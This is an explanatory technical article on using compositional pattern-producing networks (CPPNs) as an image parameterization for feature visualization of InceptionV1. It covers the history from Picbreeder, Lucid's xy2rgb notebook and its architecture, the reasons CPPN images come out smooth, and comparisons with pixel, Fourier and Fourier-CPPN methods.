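# CPPN image parameterization for feature visualization of neural networks

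## Feature visualization and networks that draw images

Feature visualization is a method for studying a trained neural network by making an image that strongly activates a chosen part of it. Training sets a network's weights, which are its internal numbers, by gradient descent. This algorithm calculates how a slight change in each weight would change the error on the training examples, adjusts every weight a little to lower the error, and repeats. After training, feature visualization applies the same technique to the input image, while the weights of the network under study, called the target network, stay fixed.

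Researchers usually store that image as a grid of pixels and adjust the pixels. *Differentiable Image Parameterizations* (Mordvintsev, Pezzotti and colleagues, 2018) described an alternative in which a second, small network draws the image and the optimization adjusts that network's weights. The second network is a compositional pattern-producing network (CPPN), which the computer scientist Kenneth Stanley devised about a decade earlier while looking for a compact way to imitate the growth of embryos.

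### Optimizing an image

The target network is typically a convolutional network trained to classify photographs. Its neurons are arranged in layers. Within a layer, neurons that apply the same weights at different positions in the image form a channel. One channel might respond to curves anywhere in the image, and another to fur.

A researcher first picks an objective, the number that the image should raise. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) lists several, including the activation of one neuron at one position, a whole channel, a whole layer, and the network's score for an output class. Most of the paper's images use the channel objective, which is the channel's mean activation over all positions.

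Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, write the task as a formula. Let θ stand for the fixed weights, x for the image and a(θ, x) for the activation in question. The aim is to find

x* = the image x for which a(θ, x) is largest,

and the simplest approach starts from random noise and repeats the step

new x = x + ε · ∂a/∂x.

The derivative ∂a/∂x has one entry for every colour value of every pixel, and each entry is the rate at which the activation would rise if that value rose. Backpropagation, the algorithm that computes gradients during training, computes all the entries in one backward pass through the target network. The researcher finds the step size ε, a small number, by trial. The procedure climbs to a nearby peak, which may not be the highest. Erhan, Bengio and others introduced the problem in 2009 as "activation maximization",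 a name still in use.

One could instead search a collection of photographs for those that activate the neuron most, but photographs contain many things. Nguyen and colleagues point out that if a neuron fires at a picture of a bird on a branch, we can't tell from the picture whether it is responding to the bird or the branch. An image optimized from noise should contain mainly what raised the activation.

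### Why free pixels fill with noise

The simple procedure works badly. Olah and colleagues found that it fills the image with fine, meaningless texture that the network responds to strongly. After long optimization, some of what the neuron detects in ordinary photographs also appears, but the texture dominates. Engineers call such texture high-frequency because its brightness and colour alternate over a few pixels.

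Part of the cause is how convolutional networks shrink an image. A convolution slides a small grid of weights, the kernel, across the image, and many networks move it two pixels at a time, a stride of 2. *Smooth Deep Saliency* (2024) isolates the effect using a 16 × 16 image, a 2 × 2 kernel with the weights 1, 1, 1 and −1, and a stride of 2. Each pixel is then multiplied by exactly one of the four weights. If the objective is the sum of all the outputs, the gradient at each pixel is that weight. The gradient is therefore the kernel tiled over the whole image, with +1 at three pixels in each 2 × 2 block and −1 at the fourth, whatever the image shows. Every optimization step adds a little of this pattern to the image.

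Pooling layers, which reduce each small block of values to one number, have a similar effect. *Saliency strikes back* (2023) shows that the gradients of ResNet50, a standard image classifier, have more high-frequency power when its pooling layers keep the largest value in each block than when they take the average. Averaging reduces the problem but does not remove it.

Olah and colleagues say they do not fully understand why the patterns form, and strides and pooling are probably only part of the cause. They suspect a close link to adversarial examples, images with tiny alterations that make a network misclassify them. Nguyen and colleagues add that because each pixel changes independently of its neighbours, scattering fragments of an object over the image raises the activation more easily than assembling one coherent object. Their image for "bell pepper", for example, contains several pieces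 of pepper but no whole one.

The difficulty persists with newer target networks. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) uses a model of brain responses to optimize images for the fusiform face area, a region that responds to faces. When the optimization ran at full resolution from the start, the predicted response there was 3.59 times the average over the other regions. Starting at 64 × 64 pixels and increasing to 256 × 256 in stages raised the ratio to 13.33. The proposed explanation is that the coarse structure settles before fine texture becomes available.

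### Changing what the optimizer adjusts

One remedy is to start with a small image. Other methods penalize differences between neighbouring pixels, blur the gradient, or shift and rotate the image slightly at every step so that fragile patterns no longer increase the activation. Another option is to adjust the weights of a network that draws the image, instead of adjusting the pixels directly.

An image parameterization is the set of numbers that the optimizer adjusts, together with the rule that turns those numbers into an image. In the pixel parameterization the numbers are the colour values and the rule does almost nothing. In the Fourier parameterization the numbers are the strengths and phases of waves that sum to the image, with a scaling that lets coarse waves change faster than fine ones. Write w for the numbers and x = g(w) for the image. The chain rule of calculus then gives the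 gradient that the optimizer needs:

∂a/∂w = ∂a/∂x · ∂x/∂w.

The first factor is the same pixel gradient as before, and multiplying it by the second gives the gradient with respect to w. Mordvintsev and colleagues stress that the rule g only has to be differentiable. It can even be a program that renders a three-dimensional object.

Changing how an image is parameterized can change the result of optimization even when the objective stays the same. *Differentiable Image Parameterizations* illustrates this with a toy problem in which two numbers start at random values and each descends the curve (z² − 1)², which has its lowest points at z = 1 and z = −1. When the numbers are optimized independently, they end with the same sign half the time. When each is the sum of a private part and a part they share, they end with the same sign more often, although all the original solutions are still available,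 because the new parameterization enlarges the region of starting points that leads to matching signs.

The Fourier parameterization can represent any image that pixels can, since it builds images by adding waves. Other parameterizations restrict the images that the optimizer can reach, and Mordvintsev and colleagues put the CPPN in this group.

### A picture as a function of position

A CPPN is a network that takes the coordinates of a point and returns the colour there:

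(x, y) → (r, g, b),

where r, g and b are amounts of red, green and blue. To draw a picture, a program lays a grid over a square, feeds the coordinates of each grid point into the network, and paints the point in the colour that comes out. A picture of 100 × 100 pixels takes 10,000 evaluations of the same network with the same weights. Nothing in the network fixes the number of pixels, so a finer grid yields a larger version of the same picture.

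The network is a composition of simple functions. A case with one input and one output can be worked out by hand, with the output read as brightness from −1 (black) to 1 (white). The table uses the bell-shaped Gaussian G(x) = exp(−x²) and the wave S(x) = sin(2πx). Its last row shows S(G(x)), the wave applied to the Gaussian's output.

| x | −1 | −0.75 | −0.5 | −0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
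| G(x) | 0.37 | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.94 | 1 | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.37 |
| S(x) | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| S(G(x)) | 0.74 | −0.42 | −0.98 | −0.37 | 0 | −0.37 | −0.98 | −0.42 | 0.74 |

The Gaussian gives the same value at x and −x, so its picture is a bright vertical band with matching left and right halves. The sine gives evenly spaced vertical stripes without mirror symmetry, since the left half is black where the right half is white. The composition S(G(x)) has both stripes and mirror symmetry, because the sine's input is the same at x and −x. Its darkest bands lie at x = ±0.54 and its brightest at x = ±1.18. The opposite order, G(S(x)), gives a row of identical bumps.

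The factor 2π in the sine acts as a weight. Doubling it puts more stripes across the whole picture, whereas changing a pixel would alter only that pixel. If we give the Gaussian the distance from the centre instead of x, the bands become rings. A working CPPN has more functions, weighted sums between them and separate outputs for the colours, but the principle is the same.

### From embryos to gradient descent

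Stanley proposed CPPNs in 2006 and 2007 as an abstraction of biological development. *Exploiting Regularity Without Development* (Stanley, 2006) explains that chemical gradients in an early embryo mark out the main axes of the body, and later gradients build on these to lay out segments and limbs. The Gaussian above corresponds to a gradient that peaks along the midline, and the sine to a series of segments. Cells establish their positions by exchanging signals with their neighbours while the body grows, but a computer program can give each point its coordinates directly. CPPNs therefore leave out local interaction and growth over time, and keep the layering of one pattern on another.

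Stanley evolved the networks with CPPN-NEAT, an adaptation of NEAT (NeuroEvolution of Augmenting Topologies). NEAT starts from very small networks and uses random mutations to change weights and add connections and nodes. CPPN-NEAT also gives each new node a function chosen at random from a set that includes Gaussians, sigmoids (smooth S-shaped curves) and periodic functions. A person viewed a screen of patterns, clicked on one or two as parents, and received a new generation of mutated offspring.

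Left-right symmetry appeared within three generations in all 20 separate runs. One lineage began with a rough spaceship drawn by a network with 4 hidden functions and 17 connections. By the end, the network had 9 functions and 38 connections, and the spaceship had gained tail fins and a cockpit while keeping its symmetric body. These were demonstrations, and Stanley presented them that way. A human selected the images, and there was no target picture and no comparison with another encoding.

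Picbreeder, a website that opened in 2008, let the public use the same process. As Secretan, Beato and colleagues (2011) describe in *Picbreeder*, a user saw 15 images, chose the parents of the next 15, and repeated this until one image seemed worth publishing. Any other user could then continue breeding from it, so a lineage could run for far more generations than one person would have the patience for. The networks received x, y and the distance from the centre, and returned hue, saturation and brightness. By 2011 users had published more than 7,000 images from over 140,000 generations. In *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness*, Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2026) analyse data containing 9,758 images published by the time the site stopped operating around 2016.

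The CPPN encoding favours regular shapes, but the recognizable ones came from human selection. Secretan and colleagues show pictures from CPPNs evolved with random selection, which have far more structure than random pixels but resemble nothing in particular.

Automatic selection was harder. In 2015, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune replaced the human breeder with an image classifier and obtained many images that the classifier labelled with confidence but people could not recognize. In reviewing earlier work, Earle and colleagues note that evolution towards a single fixed goal fails even when the goal is a picture that Picbreeder users had already bred, whereas gradient descent on a network with a predefined architecture does well.

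A CPPN can be trained by gradient descent instead of evolution. Sines, Gaussians and sigmoids are all differentiable, so backpropagation can compute how the picture depends on every weight. Ordinary gradient descent cannot add nodes or connections, so people who trained CPPNs this way fixed the wiring in advance. Andrej Karpathy's 2014 ConvNetJS demo trains such a network to reproduce a given picture by predicting each pixel's colour from its position. Karpathy found that deeper networks tended to do this better for the same number of parameters. David Ha's 2016 experiments also used fixed, layered networks, at first with random weights, which gave abstract patterns, and then with weights trained to produce handwritten digits.

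Mordvintsev and colleagues cite both as forerunners. They dropped the example pictures and trained the weights on a feature visualization objective instead. The CPPN draws an image, the target network processes it, and the gradient of the chosen activation passes back through the target network to the pixels and then into the CPPN. Only the CPPN's weights change. According to the article's contribution note, Alexander Mordvintsev developed the CPPN parameterization. Nicola Pezzotti and Ludwig Schubert refined the final versions of the article's techniques, and Schubert was the main author of the published notebooks, which built on earlier code by Mordvintsev and Chris Olah. The code appeared in Lucid, the group's open-source library for feature visualization in TensorFlow.

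## How the CPPN is built and optimized in Lucid

The published code for the method is a notebook called xy2rgb, after the mapping from a position (x, y) to a colour. It defines the CPPN in about twenty lines and takes the target network, objectives and optimization loop from Lucid. Lucid's main function, render_vis, accepts any function that returns an image and adjusts the numbers that image depends on. By default, the image is parameterized in Fourier space, as a companion Lucid notebook shows. The xy2rgb notebook replaces this parameterization with the CPPN.

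### From coordinates to colours

The notebook first creates a square grid, with 224 points on a side for most runs. Both coordinates run from −√3 to √3. Numbers spread evenly between −r and r have a variance of r²/3, so r = √3 gives each coordinate a variance of 1.

Eight hidden layers follow. Each is a convolution with a 1 × 1 kernel, which computes 24 weighted sums of the numbers at a point and adds a constant, the bias, to each. Because the kernel covers only one point, the colour at that point depends only on its coordinates. The code uses convolutions because they are a convenient way to apply the same weights at every point of the grid.

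The layer then applies two functions to each weighted sum u, arctan(u)/0.67 and arctan²(u)/0.6. It outputs both results, so 24 sums become 48 numbers.

| u | −3 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| arctan(u)/0.67 | −1.86 | −1.17 | 0 | 1.17 | 1.86 |
| arctan²(u)/0.6 | 2.60 | 1.03 | 0 | 1.03 | 2.60 |

The first function is a smooth S-shaped curve. The second gives the same value for u and −u, like the Gaussian in the earlier example, but has a valley in the middle instead of a peak. The next layer can therefore use both a one-sided and a mirrored version of every pattern.

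A comment in the code explains the two constants. For a million numbers drawn from a normal distribution with variance 1, the arctangents have a root mean square of about 0.67, and the squared arctangents have one of about 0.6. Dividing by these constants brings the root mean square of both outputs back to about 1.

The starting weights preserve that size from layer to layer. They are random, with mean 0 and variance 1/n, where n is the number of inputs to the layer. A weighted sum of 48 inputs of typical size 1 therefore has a variance of 48 × 1/48 = 1. Without the constants, the values would shrink at every layer and vary little by the eighth.

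The output layer computes three more weighted sums, one each for red, green and blue, and a sigmoid squeezes each into the range from 0 to 1. The notebook counts the parameters, and the total is easy to reproduce:

| Layer | Inputs | Sums | Weights | Biases | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hidden layer | 2 | 24 | 48 | 24 | 72 |
| Each of the other seven hidden layers | 48 | 24 | 1,152 | 24 | 1,176 |
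| Output layer | 48 | 3 | 144 | 3 | 147 |

The CPPN has 72 + 7 × 1,176 + 147 = 8,451 parameters, however large the picture is. A picture of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values, about 18 times as many. However, the CPPN needs more computation, because drawing the picture once takes 8,256 multiplications at each of 50,176 points, or about 414 million, whereas a pixel parameterization already stores the final colours.

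### How the gradient reaches the weights

The output layer's weights start at zero instead of random values, and its biases also start at zero. The sigmoid of zero is 0.5, so the first image is a flat mid-grey regardless of what the hidden layers compute.

Let x_c(p) be the amount of colour c at point p, and let a be the activation that the image should raise. For any weight w in the CPPN, the chain rule given earlier becomes

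∂a/∂w = Σ ∂a/∂x_c(p) · ∂x_c(p)/∂w,

where the first factor is again the pixel gradient and the sum runs over every point and all three colours. For a 224 × 224 image it has up to 150,528 terms.

The output layer is the easiest place to see what this amounts to. Let v be the weight that connects one of the last 48 hidden patterns, h, to the colour c. The sigmoid's derivative is x_c(p)(1 − x_c(p)), which equals 1/4 everywhere in the grey image, so the first gradient for v is

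∂a/∂v = ¼ Σ ∂a/∂x_c(p) · h(p),

now summed over the points only. The sum is large when h is bright in the places where more of colour c would raise the activation and dark where less would. It is negative when h has the opposite arrangement. The hidden patterns are still random at this stage, and the first step simply mixes them into a faint picture according to how well each one matches the pixel gradient.

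The first step changes only the 147 parameters of the output layer, because the gradient is multiplied by the output weights on its way back to the hidden layers, and those weights are all still zero. From the second step onwards, the output weights are nonzero and the gradient reaches all eight hidden layers.

The same formulas show why changing one weight alters the whole picture. Raising v by a small amount δ adds δ · h(p) to the sum behind colour c at every point, so the colour changes wherever h is not zero. In the first hidden layer, changing a weight that multiplies the horizontal coordinate tilts or stretches one pattern across the entire grid, and seven further layers build on the altered pattern. *Differentiable Image Parameterizations* links these global effects to the way the main shapes appear early in the optimization and the fine details later.

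### The optimization run

The target network is InceptionV1, an image classifier from Google also known as GoogLeNet. The notebook's first example maximizes channel 77 of mixed4b_3x3_pre_relu, a layer in the middle of the network. The suffix "pre_relu" means that the objective uses the channel's values before the rectifier (ReLU), which replaces negative values with zero. The rectifier passes back no gradient where its input is negative, so using the values before it gives the optimizer a gradient even while the channel is inactive.

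According to the documentation of Lucent, a PyTorch version of Lucid, InceptionV1 takes colour values from −117 to 138, so the library has to rescale the sigmoid's output to that range before passing the image to the network. The run uses the channel objective, and the Adam optimizer updates the CPPN's weights at each step.

Adam is a form of gradient descent that divides each weight's step by the recent size of its gradients. Its steps are therefore roughly the same size for every weight, at most about the learning rate, which is 0.005 here. Most of the hidden weights start with a typical size of 0.14, so around 30 steps in one direction can double one. The run lasts 512 steps, more than enough to change the random starting weights substantially. The notebook displays the image after 32, 64, 128, 256 and 512 steps. It sets no random seed, so a second run starts from different hidden patterns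 and produces a different image.

The CPPN notebook also passes an empty list of transformations, which turns off the random image transformations that feature visualization commonly uses to suppress noise. Lucent's default set pads the image by 12 pixels on each side, shifts it twice, rescales it by a factor between 0.9 and 1.1 and rotates it by up to 10 degrees, with new random values at each step. Without these transformations, any reduction in noise has to come from the parameterization. The next section discusses why the images are smooth.

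Before the first visualization, the notebook tests whether the CPPN can learn by training it on the XOR function, which returns 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The objective rewards black in the top-left and bottom-right corners of a 64 × 64 image and white in the other two corners. The remaining 4,092 pixels don't affect it. InceptionV1 doesn't affect the result either, because the objective is computed directly from the image. Training runs for about ten steps at a learning rate of 0.01. The notebook describes the resulting images as reasonable, which is enough to confirm that gradients reach the weights and that the network can represent a pattern that no single weighted sum of x and y could produce. The test doesn't measure how much detail the network can represent.

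### Other activations and depths

The notebook repeats the channel 77 run with three other activation functions. One keeps the two arctangent outputs but shifts the squared one so that its average is zero:

(arctan²(u) − 0.45)/0.396.

Another is a rectifier with a similar correction, (max(u, 0) − 0.40)/0.58. The last is the absolute value |u|, which needs no constant because its mean square is 1 when u has variance 1.

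The notebook presents the results as pictures, without activation scores. Switching to the rectifier or the absolute value also shrinks the network, because these functions return one number for each sum instead of two, so every later layer has 24 inputs instead of 48. The network then has 72 + 7 × 600 + 75 = 4,347 parameters, about half the original number. If an image looks simpler with the rectifier, the cause may be the shape of the function or the smaller network.

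*Differentiable Image Parameterizations* reports that the architecture strongly affects how the images look and that deeper CPPNs produce finer detail than shallow ones. This is a visual observation, and the article does not measure detail against depth. It is consistent with how the network works, since each layer can fold and bend patterns that earlier layers have already folded. It also agrees with Karpathy's remark about depth, mentioned above, although that remark was about reproducing a given picture.

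Instance normalization, which is off by default, rescales each of a layer's patterns to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 across the image. Turning it on would make the colour at a point depend slightly on the rest of the grid, because the mean and variance are computed over all the points. The CPPN would then no longer be strictly a function of position.

Noon's *What is a CPPN?* includes a browser tool that follows the 2018 design and lets readers try different architectures without installing anything. They can add layers, change the number of channels and choose an activation function for each layer. The tool can train the network to copy a pasted image, typically in 2,000 to 3,000 passes, but it does not do feature visualization.

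### Larger pictures and blended weights

A second function in the notebook, render_story, records the optimization as a video with one frame for each of the 512 steps, then saves the final weights. It uses a slightly lower learning rate of 0.004. The notebook runs it on nine objectives. Seven are channels in the middle blocks of InceptionV1, and the other two belong to a side branch that makes its own class predictions. One of these two is a class score, so the method is not limited to hidden channels.

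To draw a larger picture, the notebook loads a set of saved weights and evaluates the same network on an 800 × 800 grid instead of 224 × 224. The coordinates still run from −√3 to √3, so the spacing shrinks from about 0.0155 to 0.0043, and the new points fall between the old ones. The notebook doesn't optimize the weights any further or run InceptionV1 on the larger image.

The notebook also morphs one visualization into another by blending their weights. With w₁ and w₂ as the two saved sets and t as a number that rises from 0 to 1, each frame uses the weights

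w = (1 + t(1 − t)) · ((1 − t)w₁ + t·w₂).

The second bracket is a weighted average. The first is a factor that a comment in the code labels "exaggerating". It equals 1 at both ends, so the original pictures return unchanged, and reaches 1.25 halfway. The comment doesn't give a reason for the factor, but it probably offsets the shrinkage that averaging causes. Averaging two unrelated sets of weights makes them smaller, because positive values often partly cancel negative ones, and smaller weights give flatter, greyer pictures. If the two sets have the same typical size, the weights at the midpoint are about 0.71 times that size, and the factor raises them to about 0.88 times.

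The value of t follows a cosine curve, so the animation slows near both pictures. Over five seconds it goes from the first picture to the second and back, so it can repeat without a jump.

Blending the weights of two CPPNs changes the patterns that make up the picture, so shapes bend and move across the frame, whereas a cross-fade between two photographs would show both at half strength in the middle. *Differentiable Image Parameterizations* recommends the intermediate frames for their looks, and they are best viewed that way. The two CPPNs started from different random weights, so a channel in one has no particular relation to the same-numbered channel in the other. The notebook optimizes only the two endpoints, and a frame halfway between them need not activate either target channel.

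### Running the code today

The original notebook no longer runs as published. It imports its convolution layers from contrib, a package that Google removed in TensorFlow 2, and Lucid never added support for that version. The notebook's instructions recommend a command that switches Colab, Google's hosted notebook service, back to TensorFlow 1, but Google has since withdrawn it, as a reply in the forum thread *How to run old version tensorflow notebook on Google colab with tensorflow* confirms. A fix is unlikely, since the most recent release, Lucid (2021), is version 0.3.10, and the software index Ecosyste.ms lists the repository as archived, with its last change in February 2023.

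Users can run the notebook locally by recreating its old environment with TensorFlow 1.15 and Python 3.7 or earlier, since Python 3.8 works only with TensorFlow 2.2 and later. They can also port the code to TensorFlow 2. TensorFlow's upgrade script converts most old commands automatically, but any use of contrib needs manual attention, according to the upgrade guide. The part of contrib that this notebook uses is available separately as the tf_slim package. There is also a modified copy of Lucid for TensorFlow 2, which lists the CPPN notebook among its notebooks.

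Lucent is the simpler choice for new work. According to its credits, Lim Swee Kiat first adapted Lucid to PyTorch, and Tom Lieberum wrote the documentation and developed the library further. Lucent is not affiliated with the original Lucid team. Its developers still describe it as pre-alpha software, although Ecosyste.ms lists changes as late as March 2025.

Lucid's notebook defines the CPPN as a function in one of its cells, whereas Lucent includes it in the library as param.cppn. Lucent's defaults match the 2018 design, with eight hidden layers of 24 channels, the composite arctangent activation, three outputs, no normalization and a grid from −√3 to √3. To reproduce the 2018 run, the user also has to pass render_vis an empty list of transformations, because it otherwise applies random ones, and supply Adam with a learning rate of 0.005. The target network also matters. Lucent's guide loads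 PyTorch's GoogLeNet, whose layers have different names, but Lucent also provides a copy of InceptionV1 that keeps Lucid's names, such as mixed4a.

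## How the images differ from pixel and Fourier results

Optimizing the same objective with two different parameterizations can produce very different images. *Differentiable Image Parameterizations* gives four reasons. A parameterization can make the optimization easier, enlarge the region of starting points that leads to a particular solution (as in the toy problem described earlier), or restrict the images the optimizer can reach. It can also describe something other than a flat image, such as a three-dimensional object that a program renders from a new angle at each step.

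The Fourier parameterization mainly eases the optimization, whereas a CPPN restricts which images the optimizer can reach.

### How one step changes the image

A single formula shows the difference. Let x be the list of the image's colour values, 150,528 of them for a 224 × 224 picture, and let w be the parameters. J is the matrix of the derivatives ∂x/∂w, with one row for each colour value and one column for each parameter. By the chain rule, the gradient for the parameters is Jᵀ · ∂a/∂x, where Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns swapped. Plain gradient ascent adds ε times this gradient to w, and a small change in w changes the image by about J times that change. Therefore

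change in x ≈ ε · JJᵀ · ∂a/∂x.

The image gradient ∂a/∂x depends only on the target network, the objective and the current image. The parameterization affects the step through the matrix JJᵀ, whose entries give how much the gradient at one colour value changes another.

With pixels, each parameter is one colour value, so J and JJᵀ are both the identity matrix. The image therefore moves exactly along the gradient, including the fine texture that strides and pooling add to it.

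For the Fourier parameterization, Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, give a formula that amounts to

x = F⁻¹(z · s),

where z holds the coefficients of the waves, s holds a fixed scaling factor for each wave, and F⁻¹ is the inverse Fourier transform. If the transform preserves lengths, JJᵀ splits the gradient into waves, multiplies each wave by s², and adds them up again. Suppose that s is inversely proportional to frequency. A wave with 4 cycles across the image then has ten times the factor of a wave with 40 cycles, and an equally strong push moves it 100 times as far. If s were the same for every wave, the Fourier parameterization would behave just like pixels.

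None of the factors is zero, so JJᵀ has full rank and a suitable gradient can move the image in any direction. Lucid also mixes the colour channels to remove the correlation between them, but this step is reversible and leaves the rank unchanged.

For the CPPN, J has 150,528 rows but only 8,451 columns, one for each weight and bias. The rank of JJᵀ is therefore at most 8,451, or 5.6% of the rank for pixels. At the first step, when only the output layer's parameters affect the picture, the rank is at most 147. J also depends on the current weights, so the available directions change during the run. The reachable images form a curved surface with at most 8,451 dimensions in a 150,528-dimensional space.

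| Parameterization | Effect of JJᵀ on the image gradient | Rank for a 224 × 224 image | During the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel | None | 150,528 | Constant |
| Fourier | Strengthens coarse waves relative to fine ones | 150,528 | Constant |
| CPPN | Keeps only changes that the weights can produce | At most 8,451 | Changes with the weights |

The formula leaves out Adam and the output sigmoid. Adam gives every parameter a step of similar size, which would cut the advantage in the Fourier example from 100-fold to about tenfold. The sigmoid slows changes to colour values that are already close to 0 or 1. Neither Adam nor the sigmoid raises the CPPN's limit, because any small change in its weights still changes the image by J times that amount.

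*Feature Visualization* leaves open whether the Fourier scaling only speeds up the ascent or also leads to different peaks. The images kept improving as the number of steps grew exponentially, which suggests that an ordinary run stops long before it reaches a peak. But the scaling also seemed to reduce high-frequency patterns even without any other regularization. A CPPN restricts the ascent to images it can generate, however many steps are taken.

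### Why the CPPN's images are smooth

*Differentiable Image Parameterizations* compares the CPPN's images to light-painting, in which artists such as Stephen Knapp shape coloured beams with prisms and mirrors. Colours flow into one another along smooth curves. The article calls the metaphor fragile because light beams can only add to one another, whereas a CPPN can also subtract through negative weights.

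The way coordinate networks learn explains the smoothness better than the small number of parameters does. Neighbouring points have almost the same coordinates, so changing a weight usually affects them almost equally. An update that changes one pixel therefore changes its neighbours too, and gradients that alternate in sign from pixel to pixel mostly cancel. A small number of parameters would not guarantee smoothness by itself, because a different parameterization could use 8,451 numbers to fill a corner of the image with noise and leave the rest grey.

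Tancik, Srinivasan and colleagues (2020), in *Fourier Features Let Networks Learn High Frequency Functions in Low Dimensional Domains*, analysed this bias in coordinate networks, among which they count CPPNs. Their main tool, the neural tangent kernel, is the average of JJᵀ over random starting weights. The theory covers very wide networks that learn to reproduce a target picture in very small steps. In that case JJᵀ hardly changes during training, and the error separates into patterns that shrink independently. After t steps, the error in pattern i has shrunk by the factor

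exp(−ελᵢt),

where λᵢ is the number by which JJᵀ multiplies that pattern. For an ordinary coordinate network, λᵢ falls rapidly as the pattern becomes finer. If a fine pattern has a λ one hundredth that of a coarse pattern, its error has shrunk by only about 4.5% when the coarse error has shrunk by 99%. This would also explain why a CPPN's main shapes appear before its fine details.

Tancik and colleagues tested the bias on photographs. They trained networks with four layers of 256 channels on a quarter of the pixels in each picture and measured the error on the rest. Networks that received plain coordinates had an average peak signal-to-noise ratio of 19.32 decibels, where higher is better. With sines and cosines of the coordinates at 256 random frequencies as input instead, the average rose to 25.57 decibels, which corresponds to about a quarter of the squared error.

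Unlike these networks, Lucid's CPPN has only 24 channels per layer, uses arctangents instead of rectifiers, and has no target picture to copy, so the theory doesn't strictly apply. Its predictions still match the published images, and low-frequency bias is the most likely reason for their smoothness.

The CPPN's bias toward smooth images suppresses noise even without random transformations, but it can also suppress features that the target network detects. *Feature Visualization* makes the same criticism of methods that penalize high frequencies, because they discourage sharp edges along with noise. If a channel responds to fine fur, a smooth CPPN image may leave out the texture that activates it. Feeding sines and cosines into the CPPN would probably restore the detail but also bring back some of the noise.

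*Differentiable Image Parameterizations* also describes the results as "infinite-resolution" images. A CPPN can fill a grid of any density, but the objective depends only on the points in the original grid, and the CPPN's smooth functions determine the picture between them. Tesfaldet, Snelgrove and Vazquez (2019), in *Fourier-CPPNs for Image Synthesis*, compare the effect to enlarging vector graphics, which keeps edges clean but adds no detail.

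### A measured comparison with a Fourier-CPPN

Tesfaldet and colleagues considered CPPN images too smooth and tried to add detail. Their Fourier-CPPN keeps the eight hidden layers of the 2018 design but replaces the output layer. At each point, the new layer outputs the coefficients of a 10 × 10 set of waves for each colour, and an inverse Fourier transform turns these into the colour of that point. The ordinary CPPN is the special case with only the coefficient of the constant term.

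The Fourier-CPPN uses the CPPN's tendency to give similar outputs at neighbouring points. Where its coefficients are constant, the picture has a texture that repeats every 10 pixels, rather than the patch of flat colour that an ordinary CPPN produces when its output is constant.

The first test, image reconstruction, measured how closely each network could reproduce a given picture. The error was the mean squared difference between the activations that the original and the copy produced in VGG-19, an image classifier. The average error was 1.6 × 10⁵ for the 2018 CPPN and 1.07 × 10⁵ for the Fourier-CPPN, about a third lower, and the Fourier-CPPN did better on every picture. The 2018 CPPN smeared tiger fur and paisley patterns, and in a picture of a honeycomb it failed to reproduce one patch of the lattice at all.

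Some of the improvement may come from the extra parameters rather than the waves, since the comparison doesn't separate the two effects. If the new output layer produces a real and an imaginary part for each coefficient, it has 29,400 parameters instead of 147.

The second test was texture synthesis, in which the new image must match the correlations between VGG-19's channels but can arrange the texture freely. Tesfaldet and colleagues judged these results by eye. The ordinary CPPN left large areas flat or smoothly shaded, and for a picture of bubbles it captured little beyond the approximate colours. The Fourier-CPPN reproduced both large and small bubbles, but some areas showed periodic tiling.

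Texture synthesis was harder than reconstruction for both networks. Since the Fourier-CPPN could reproduce photographs in detail, Tesfaldet and colleagues suspect that the optimization got stuck at poor solutions. A network may therefore be able to represent an image that the optimization fails to find.

Neither task maximizes the activation of a neuron or channel, and neither comparison includes a pixel or Fourier parameterization. The results confirm that the 2018 CPPN loses fine detail, but they don't measure how much this loss affects feature visualizations.

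### High scores for unrecognizable images

The experiment mentioned earlier, in which a classifier replaced the human breeder, compared pixels with CPPNs, but it used evolution instead of gradients. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) evolved images for AlexNet, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. Their algorithm kept the best image found so far for each class. It repeatedly picked one of these images, mutated it, and used the result to replace the current best image in any class where it scored higher.

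One version mutated the values of a 256 × 256 grid of pixels directly, while the other mutated CPPNs, which could also gain nodes and connections. The network's median confidence for the directly encoded images was 21.59% after 20,000 generations. Its median confidence for the CPPN images reached 88.11% after only 5,000 generations, similar to its confidence on real photographs.

The large gap between the pixel and CPPN encodings reflects how easily evolution found high-scoring images with each. Random mutations of thousands of separate pixels rarely produce a coherent pattern, whereas a mutation in a CPPN can change a whole pattern. But a grid of pixels can hold any picture that a CPPN draws at the same size, and Nguyen and colleagues also reached 99.99% confidence with gradient ascent on pixels. The gap is therefore weak evidence about gradient-trained CPPNs.

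Nguyen and colleagues had hoped for recognizable images like those on Picbreeder. Most of the results were unrecognizable, but a viewer who knew the label could often see a connection. The "baseball" image had red stitching on white, and the "remote control" image had a grid of buttons. Many images repeated such a motif. When the researchers removed some of the copies, the network's confidence often fell slightly, so the CPPN's tendency to repeat patterns was not the only cause of the repetition.

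Nguyen and colleagues' explanation is that a classifier only has to tell classes apart, so an image can score highly with a few features that distinguish its class, even if it lacks the object's overall shape and looks nothing like the training photographs. Some of these features were common to several networks. A second network with the same architecture but different starting weights gave 64.4% of the images the same label on average. Agreement between AlexNet and GoogLeNet was about 20%.

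A high activation and a clean, regular picture therefore do not establish what a neuron normally detects. The image shows one thing that activates the neuron, but the neuron may respond to quite different things in photographs. Knowing the label also makes the image easier to interpret, so a reader who expects a baseball may find the stitching more convincing than they should.

### Newer methods and the missing comparison

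The Fourier parameterization has also had problems since 2018. Fel and colleagues report that it fails on modern architectures, however many random transformations one adds. They made ten Fourier images for each of the 1,000 class scores of a vision transformer (ViT), a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches. On average, the images had much more high-frequency energy than photographs. They did not see this in older networks such as VGG, and suggest that the scaling can no longer suppress fine waves in very deep networks. This is consistent with the formula above, since the scaling slows the growth of fine waves without excluding them, and a strong or persistent gradient can still build them up.

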